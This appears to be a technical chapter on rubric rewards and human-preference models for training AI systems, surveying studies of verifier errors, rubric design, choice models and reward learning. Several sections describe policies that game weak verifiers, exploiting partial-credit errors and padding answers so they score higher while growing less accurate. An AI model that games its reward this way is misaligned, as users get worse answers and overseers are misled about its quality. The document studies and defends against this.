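Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed an experiment to separate a verifier's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. They did each training run twice, changing only the verifier, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak one and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

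A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore comes from the verifier.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected. The table gives this share alongside each verifier's accuracy on the untrained model's responses, measured against the panel's majority vote.

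| Verifier and field | Agreement with panel | Judgements that wrongly gave credit | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% |

One verifier wrongly gave credit in a tenth of its judgements before training, but by the end most of its new credits were wrong. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. The share of wrong credits did not trend upwards under the strong verifier. Under the weak medical verifier, policy versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the same result as the small one, with the share starting near 39% and rising about 25 points.

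Part of the climb may occur because few new credits are genuine once a model stops improving. Criteria that the verifier grades inconsistently then make up a larger share of new credits, even if the model exploits the verifier no more than before. But the model trained with the weak verifier also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, which erased about a fifth of the gain but left it above its starting score. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

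The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong verifier scored about 80 and the weak one about 75. Measured against human experts, the strong verifier was as good as the panel, and the weak one was not as far behind as the table suggests. Still, requiring all three members to reject a credit guards against errors peculiar to one model.

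### Three kinds of verifier error

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three kinds of error, each making up roughly a third of the cases.

In the first kind (36.0%), the verifier accepts a response that satisfies only some parts of a criterion. The criterion might require three causes of chest pain and a statement of which is most dangerous, and the verifier gives credit for the three causes alone. In the second (34.6%), the verifier treats something implied as if the response had stated it, such as counting "chest pain can be serious" as an instruction to call an ambulance. In the third (29.4%), the verifier accepts a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

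The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly identical and barely changed during training. A better verifier therefore leaves fewer errors to exploit but does not eliminate any particular kind.

Running three frontier models as graders at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being prompted. Under the weak verifiers, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the verifier's own score kept rising almost to the end.

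In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine when the rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the model's score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, and its main difficulty was identifying which criteria would apply.

### Graders with and without the rubric

Even a perfect verifier would not correct the rubric's faults. To look for these, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's responses with those of the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

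The graders without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that require something to be present, and only 8.6% to criteria about accuracy or things to avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts a response should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. After training, the model satisfied more of the criteria that require something to be present (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those about accuracy or things to avoid. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the graders without the rubric did not rate the responses any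 safer.

However, the prompt told these graders to mark a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one, which favours the untrained model. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on accuracy and things to avoid. The graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both kinds of grading produced a clear winner. Each configuration had only one training run.

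### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum. Its experiments measure the coverage and appropriateness of medical responses. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

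The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. An edited answer could therefore omit the key advice, add a medical term and score higher than the original.

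ProRubric, the proposed remedy, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the response does something such as delaying urgent care, whatever else the response contains.

In the chest-pain rubric, one group could cover calling an ambulance and not waiting until morning (10 points), another could cover the causes and hospital tests (6), and a third could cover the later advice and headings (4). The short response still scores 10/20. The long one gets no points for the first group and drops from 15/20 to 10/20. Grouping removes the long response's advantage but doesn't put the short one ahead, because the group scores are still added together.

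| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Changing how the verdicts combine helped, but strict grouping was not essential. In medicine, a simpler verifier that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well as ProRubric. In science, ProRubric did clearly better than both simpler versions.

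Even the best of these rewards recovered less than 40% of the appropriateness that was lost with the weighted sum. The remaining loss is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics fail to penalise much of what makes an answer bad. ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

In blind comparisons without a rubric, two grading models preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum in 66% and 94% of medical pairs, which supports the medical result. In science, one grader preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so preferences given without a rubric can evidently depend heavily on the grader. Both graders almost always preferred the trained model in creative and other writing tasks, so the harm is not a general effect of training on rubrics.

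### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change which criteria enter it. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The method is meant to keep a stock phrase or layout aimed at one criterion from earning reward every time.

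In one study, Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and graded on separate benchmarks by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak. People who train on learned rewards call this pattern over-optimisation.

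Dropping half the criteria raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% of them gave a slightly lower score in medicine than dropping none.

Dropout barely changed a model's peak score, which in medicine was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped and 31.2% without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have produced a model almost as good as dropout's best, and in science a far better one than dropout's final model. Finding the peak requires a trustworthy grader, and the stronger grader here cost 20 times as much as the verifier. The warning sign from the Scale AI experiment might identify the peak more cheaply.

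Nearly every result comes from a single run, and in the one setting that was repeated, the gain disappeared. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, one run with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2%, 3 points above the ordinary run's 23.2%, but a second run with the same setting averaged 23.1%. The science gains for the 8-billion-parameter model are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

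Dropout also does little to reduce compensation. Averaged over many steps, it shrinks every difference in the weighted sum by the same factor, and the training algorithm then rescales the scores anyway. It does add noise, which is greatest for a response whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The long answer about chest pain leads on four criteria, so it would usually keep its lead.

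Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups at once, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, although it did worse in the earlier pair of 4-billion-parameter medical runs.

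### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the gaps in a rubric before a policy learns to exploit them. Their system, RubricArmor, uses one language model to write a response that satisfies every criterion but contains a serious defect. Asked for the capital of France, for example, the model might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. The verifier confirms that the response earns full reward, and a separate model, the quality judge, confirms that the defect is real and serious.

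Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. This process resembles the 2021 method that searched for driving environments where a reward would fail, but a language model makes the repair instead of a designer.

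The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better response 70.1% of the time, the strongest competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out an actual bad response.

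Three small models were trained on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the win rate on a benchmark that corrects for length rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the strongest competitor. For Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%.

The models trained on RubricArmor's rubrics still did best after corrections for length and style, two common targets of hacking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. The attacks are also only a model's predictions of what a policy might do, and a policy under long training may find others. If the quality judge mistakes a sound response for a defective one, the mistake can enter the rubric, and training will then penalise the sound response.

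## Models of how a person chooses between two behaviours

People who could not write a rubric can often say which of two responses is better, but a learning algorithm can recover a reward from their answers only if it has a model of how they choose.

### Deriving the Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice model starts from a person who has a definite reward for each option but perceives it with a random error. Comparing routes A and B, the owner of the cup robot picks B if

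$$r(B) + \varepsilon_B > r(A) + \varepsilon_A.$$

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, obtain the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of an error below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Let $d = r(B) - r(A)$. If the error on B happens to be $x$, the owner picks B whenever the error on A is below $x + d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $x$, with the substitution $u = e^{-x}$, gives

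$$P(B \succ A) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u}\, e^{-u e^{-d}}\, du = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = \sigma(d).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal.

Suppose the owner's reward subtracts half a point per second and two points for passing over the laptop. Routes A, B and C are then worth −4, −3 and −4.5. The owner picks B over A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, B over C with probability $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, and A over C with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. The first two probabilities determine the third, because each probability depends only on the difference in reward between the two routes.

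To learn a reward, an algorithm looks for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. In practice it minimises the average loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)\big).$$

With the rewards above, the summed loss increases by 0.31 if the person chooses B over A and by 1.31 if they choose A over B. A model that gives every answer a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69, so a useful choice model must have a lower average loss than that.

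If the errors are $s$ times the standard size, the probability becomes $\sigma(d/s)$, where $s$ is the noise scale.

| Answer | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| A over C | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

As $s$ shrinks towards zero the owner becomes perfectly consistent, and as it grows the answers approach coin tosses.

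### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the value of every route leaves the differences in reward unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Zeng and colleagues note that many rewards generally fit the data equally well until someone fixes the reward of one reference option. The missing constant is harmless for the three complete routes because it raises them all equally. It is also harmless for a chatbot whose raters compare responses to the same prompt, because even a different constant for each prompt would not change the ranking of responses to that prompt.

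The scale of the rewards is also undetermined unless the noise in the answers is known. Rewards of −8, −6 and −9 with a noise scale of 2 predict the same answers as −4, −3 and −4.5 with a noise scale of 1. Developers normally set the noise scale to 1, so they learn the reward divided by the true noise scale. If one group of raters is half as consistent as another, its learned rewards come out half as large, even if both groups want the same thing equally strongly. The ranking stays the same, but in training with a KL penalty, the smaller rewards keep the policy trained on the less consistent group's answers closer to the reference policy.

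Some noise in the owner's answers is useful. If the owner never made an error, the answers would reveal only how the owner ranks the behaviours, and a wide range of laptop penalties fits the same ranking. The Bradley–Terry model has no finite solution for error-free answers, because a larger gap between the rewards always fits them a little better.

When outcomes depend on chance, knowing how a person ranks them is not enough to identify the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A person who judges by outcomes and never makes errors prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is better than the safe action on average only if the win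 is 11. If the person sometimes made errors, their answers would distinguish the two cases, because they would choose a win of 11 over safety slightly more often than a win of 9.

### Partial return and regret

Raters in robotics experiments usually watch short clips instead of complete runs, so they don't see what happens next. Most researchers assume that people add up the rewards in each clip to get its partial return, then choose between the two clips with probabilities given by the logistic formula.

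Suppose the robot loses one point every second and the cup is six seconds from its owner. In one two-second clip the robot moves towards the owner, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each choice falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return still obtainable from situation $s$. Where chance plays no part, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

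$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big].$$

Both clips start at a value of −6. The first ends four seconds from the owner, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The second ends eight seconds away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Applying the logistic function to the difference in regret gives a probability of 0.98 that the person chooses the clip in which the robot approaches.

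The two models can also favour opposite clips. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the other shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. The partial-return model favours the first clip because the scrape is the only penalty in either clip, while the regret model favours the second.

When chance is involved, regret compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action, which removes the effect of luck. Someone who judges by partial return would like a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket, but someone who judges by regret would not. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions and care about them more than about results. In many tasks, viewers will not know what the best available action was.

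The models agree when they compare complete routes that have the same start and involve no chance. The regrets of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 1.5, and the differences between these regrets match the differences in reward. The models also agree for a chatbot's response if it is treated as a single action. The choice of model matters for robots, and it could matter for language models that people judge partway through a long task.

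### What each model can recover

Knox and colleagues compare what an algorithm could learn from unlimited answers if people followed each model exactly. Under the regret model, it can always recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. No clip can have a regret below zero, so the clips that people rank highest are exactly those in which every action is optimal, and the algorithm can learn from them which action to take in each situation. The reward itself remains partly undetermined, but only in ways that don't change the best policies. For example, adding a potential-based shaping term changes no clip's regret.

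Partial-return answers can fail to identify the best policy even if they are noisy. If the missing constant is 2 and is added to the reward for each second rather than each complete route, the robot earns +1 per second instead of −1, and every two-second clip rises from −2 to +2. All comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, but the robot will never deliver the cup because it earns a point for every second it delays.

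The problem arises whenever a policy can affect how long a run lasts. Giving every run the same length avoids it, and Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often use fixed-length runs. Comparisons of one-step clips also give no information about the discount factor, which can change the best policy.

### The delivery-van experiment

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge by regret, using a simulated van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, and gained a point for each coin and lost one for each roadblock.

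The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them these values as dollar amounts, so that the true reward was known. Participants practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Each choice model received the true reward, and the researchers fitted only its scale, then tested it on answers left out of the fitting.

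| Choice model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model gave the participants' actual answers a geometric mean probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. Regret describes the answers better, but most of the uncertainty about their choices remains. A separate check also supports the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

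The two models differed less in the rewards they learned than in these losses. With training sets of about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced a near-optimal policy. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often.

This result includes a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected solely to improve the partial return model's performance. Without that batch, the model produced policies worse than random driving. However, the participants had just learned the rewards and practised the task, which makes good decisions easier to recognise. The human data also come from one map on which nothing happens by chance.

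Regret is also harder to compute. The best policy changes whenever the learned reward does, so in principle the algorithm has to recompute $V^*$ each time. The researchers avoided this by calculating in advance which features a set of policies would encounter, then using the best of those policies to approximate $V^*$.

### Fitting people to the choice model

Developers can also keep their choice model and try to make people follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this with a similar delivery task. They showed participants each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question.

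The researchers' neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial-return judgements, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret judgements, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". In one experiment, they added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. In that experiment they also tried to encourage judgements based on a third model, change in expected return, which is regret with the effects of luck left in.

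| Intervention | Target model | People (treated/control) | Answers closer to the target model? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Better |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Better |
| Train, same task | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Worse |
| Train, same task | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
| Train, then new task | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Better |
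| Train, then new task | Regret | 10/10 | No | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reword, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significantly | Better |
| Reword, with random tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing the quantity worked best, but real developers cannot do that because calculating it requires the reward they are trying to learn. Training is practical, and in the original task it moved people towards both models. When participants moved to a new task with a spaceship, training for regret no longer measurably affected their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because participants trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. There was also less room for improvement,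 since untrained participants already matched the regret model better than participants trained on partial return matched the partial return model.

Participants trained on partial return followed that model more closely, but the learned reward was worse, as the table shows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information missing from partial-return comparisons. Getting people to conform to a choice model helps only if answers that fit the model contain enough information about the reward.

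Changing the wording of the question is the easiest intervention and had the weakest effects. In the tunnel experiment, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to make their choices follow change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. With nine or ten people per condition, a non-significant result is weak evidence that wording makes no difference. The learned rewards were judged by comparing performance curves without a statistical test.

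### Regret applied to language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to responses with several reasoning steps. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares that continuation with what the writer could have done instead.

RePO trains the policy directly on comparisons. A step has low regret if the best policy favours it more than the reference policy does and the rest of the response continues much as the best policy would. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses only the first condition. The second requires the token probabilities from the model that generated the response, so RePO has a simplified version for datasets that did not record them.

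On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts where a language model judges the responses, RePO raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B to 60.1%, compared with 44.5% for DPO. But KTO, a method based on a psychological theory of gains and losses, reached 63.9%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, RePO scored higher than KTO on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, but lower on Arena-Hard.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether RePO already treats unfinished solutions as inferior, as they expect people to. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct mathematical solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the originals. With the smaller model, adding 30,000 of these pairs raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. However, in the main results DPO scored 77.3% without the extra pairs on the same model and benchmark,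 so differences between training runs could account for much of its apparent gain.

These experiments do not test how people choose between two behaviours. Four language models generated the responses for the general comparisons, which form a synthetic dataset, and the mathematical comparisons rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. The results are evidence that a regret-based training objective can work well, but it could do so for reasons unrelated to human judgement.

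### Pooled answers and majority cycles

The regret and partial return models each describe one person with one reward, but a dataset usually pools the answers of many people. Pooled answers can fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model even when everyone has the same reward. Suppose two people share the cup owner's rewards, but one is careful, with a noise scale of 0.5, and the other is careless, with a scale of 2. Their pooled answers favour B over A 75% of the time and B over C 82% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts from these two figures that A will be chosen over C 59% of the time, but the actual share is 65%. No single reward fits all three percentages, although the ranking is still correct.

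Disagreement about the ranking can cause worse errors. Suppose three people share the household. The owner ranks the routes B, A, C. The second sits where route B passes close to his elbow, so he ranks them A, C, B. The third likes slow, careful movement and ranks them C, B, A.

| Comparison | Owner | Second person | Third person | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | B | A | B | B, two thirds |
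| A or C | A | A | C | A, two thirds |
| C or B | B | C | C | C, two thirds |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority prefers B to A, A to C and C to B. No single reward can match these majority preferences, because it would have to make B worth more than itself.

If the three comparisons are equally common in the data, the best-fitting rewards are all equal and predict an even split on every pair. If raters compare A and B four times as often as the other pairs, the fit puts B first. If they compare A and C most often, it puts A first. The learned ranking therefore depends on how often the developers happened to ask about each pair.

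*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) divides preferences into a part that some set of rewards can explain and a cyclic part, then tests whether the cyclic part is zero. A nonzero cyclic part doesn't necessarily mean that majority preferences form a cycle, since that happens only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that rewards can explain.

Individual judges may be inconsistent too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers, using sets of three answers to the same question. GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. These figures are weak evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles.

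### Why pairwise answers do not reveal the groups

One way to handle disagreement is to learn a separate reward for each type of person. If the data do not record who gave which answer, pairwise comparisons may not be enough to identify the types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the distribution of types in a mixed group requires rankings of three or more responses.

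Suppose half of a large household ranks the cup routes B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B. In a second large household, half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every comparison between two routes splits evenly in both households. But route A is everyone's second choice in the first household and a natural compromise there, while route C is in the second. No number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the two households, but asking each person for a full ranking would.

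People who have no preference and answer at random would also split every comparison evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this ambiguity. When a form forces people to choose, an answer may reflect a firm preference, indifference, or an inability to compare the options. Anonymous binary answers do not distinguish these cases, so a better algorithm cannot recover the difference from them. Asking the same person the same question again would help, because someone with a firm view will usually repeat their answer, while someone who is guessing often will not.

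Stronger assumptions can make the task easier. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies the choices of language models, which sometimes form cycles when researchers pool repeated answers. It models these choices as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models and recovers consistent orderings behind the apparent incoherence. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which covers many more kinds of mixture. The method depends on the answers coming from a few orderings with Bradley–Terry noise, an assumption that language models may satisfy better than a crowd of raters does.

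### Nash learning and cyclic preference models

Other researchers accept that preferences may be cyclic and give up the single reward. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, a network takes two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest rival. Leaving out the KL penalties, the aim is

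$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a term from game theory for a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

In the household with the majority cycle, the solution is to take each route a third of the time. Any rival route then ties on a third of trips, wins two thirds of the votes on another third and wins one third of the votes on the rest, which averages to one half. Each person gets their favourite route on a third of trips and their least favourite on another third. A reward model fitted to the same data would rate the routes equally, and with a KL penalty the robot would then choose routes as the reference policy does.

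In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) object that training a chatbot to face the toughest rival is pessimistic and lacks a clear rationale. Their alternative starts with one response and repeatedly draws another, favouring those that people prefer to the current one. They prove that this process converges quickly.

They also show that the choice of method matters little when preferences are nearly consistent. If each pairwise score is the difference between the two responses' rewards, both Nash learning and their method give the same policy as ordinary training on that reward. If the cyclic part of the scores is small, the first step of each method is close to ordinary training on a response's average score against the reference policy's responses. The second step adds most of the correction for cycles.

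Comparing responses in pairs also takes more computation. Ten responses need ten scores from an ordinary reward model, but they form 45 pairs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, reduce this cost with a model that scores response $i$ against response $j$ as

$$\big(r_i - r_j\big) + v_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

The first part is the ordinary difference in reward. In the second part, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are short lists of numbers that describe the responses, and the matrix $W$ makes this part change sign when the responses are swapped. With two numbers per response, each response can be drawn as a point on a circle, where it beats those up to half a turn behind it. The model reproduces all three two-thirds majorities if the three cup routes are a third of a turn apart, their rewards are equal, and the second part has a suitable strength.

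The network processes each response only once, as an ordinary reward model does, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute. Huang and colleagues include the ordinary reward because an earlier model with only the cyclic part cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. A policy can use the cyclic part only if it is trained with a game-like method. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model built on the small Gemma-2B-it improved on the baseline by only 1.23%. Either cycles matter little in that test or the model captures only some of them.

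### How much a wrong choice model matters

The most pessimistic theory concerns algorithms that infer a reward from a person's behaviour rather than from their comparisons. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild error in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause a very large error in the learned reward.

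*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar result for demonstrations, but also gives a condition under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Although extreme cases are possible, in the paper's experiments with several human biases the learned reward consistently improved as the assumed model came closer to the real behaviour.

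Mistakes about which options a person had can be especially harmful. If the owner chose A when only A and C were available, but the robot wrongly assumes that B was available too, it will infer that the owner cares more about two seconds than about the laptop. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some such errors do little damage, but in the most extreme case the robot mistakes the best possible feedback for the worst and learns a reward close to the opposite of the true one.

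The delivery-van results for comparisons vary similarly widely. The less accurate partial-return model led to driving that ranged from nearly optimal to worse than random, depending on the data.

The two-second clips help explain how a wrong model can still give good results. Suppose people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, and the algorithm can learn any reward for each action. It can then fit their answers perfectly by giving 0 to each second the robot moves towards the owner and −2 to each second it moves away, because those are the regrets with their signs reversed. This reward is wrong, since the true reward is −1 for every second, but a robot that maximises it still goes straight to the owner.

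The error matters when the surroundings change. If someone puts a box across the direct path, the robot has to move away from the owner for a few seconds to get around it. The learned reward still subtracts two points for each of those seconds, so the robot may wait behind the box instead.

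## Training a separate reward model on comparisons

A choice model lets developers train a reward model on people's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues scaled this idea up to video games and simulated robots in 2017, and developers later adapted it to language models.

### The loop step by step

The 2017 system runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts in a simulator while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. In the second, a person compares pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says that the pair can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked as incomparable. The third process refits the reward network to all the answers so far. The new reward changes the policy's behaviour, which supplies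 the next clips.

The network gives every step a reward, and adding these up gives each clip's partial return. If $\Delta$ is the first clip's partial return minus the second's, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with an added 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious. Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss.

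Christiano and colleagues also made every run the same length. Ending a run when the robot falls over would signal that falling matters, and they wanted the policy to learn this only from people. People make many comparisons at the start of training and fewer later, so that the system has a usable reward early but the reward can still be corrected as the behaviour changes.

### What the first experiments achieved

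Contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description and then answered each question in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to train a policy that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers generated from the true reward, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success, as a hand-written shaping term would.

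Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, raters favoured any progress towards passing another car, and the policy beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human answers comes from a single run.

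The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how well contractors would have done. They estimated that 5,000 labels would take five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of computing cost about $25, so human time was no longer much more expensive than the training itself.

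### The version for language models

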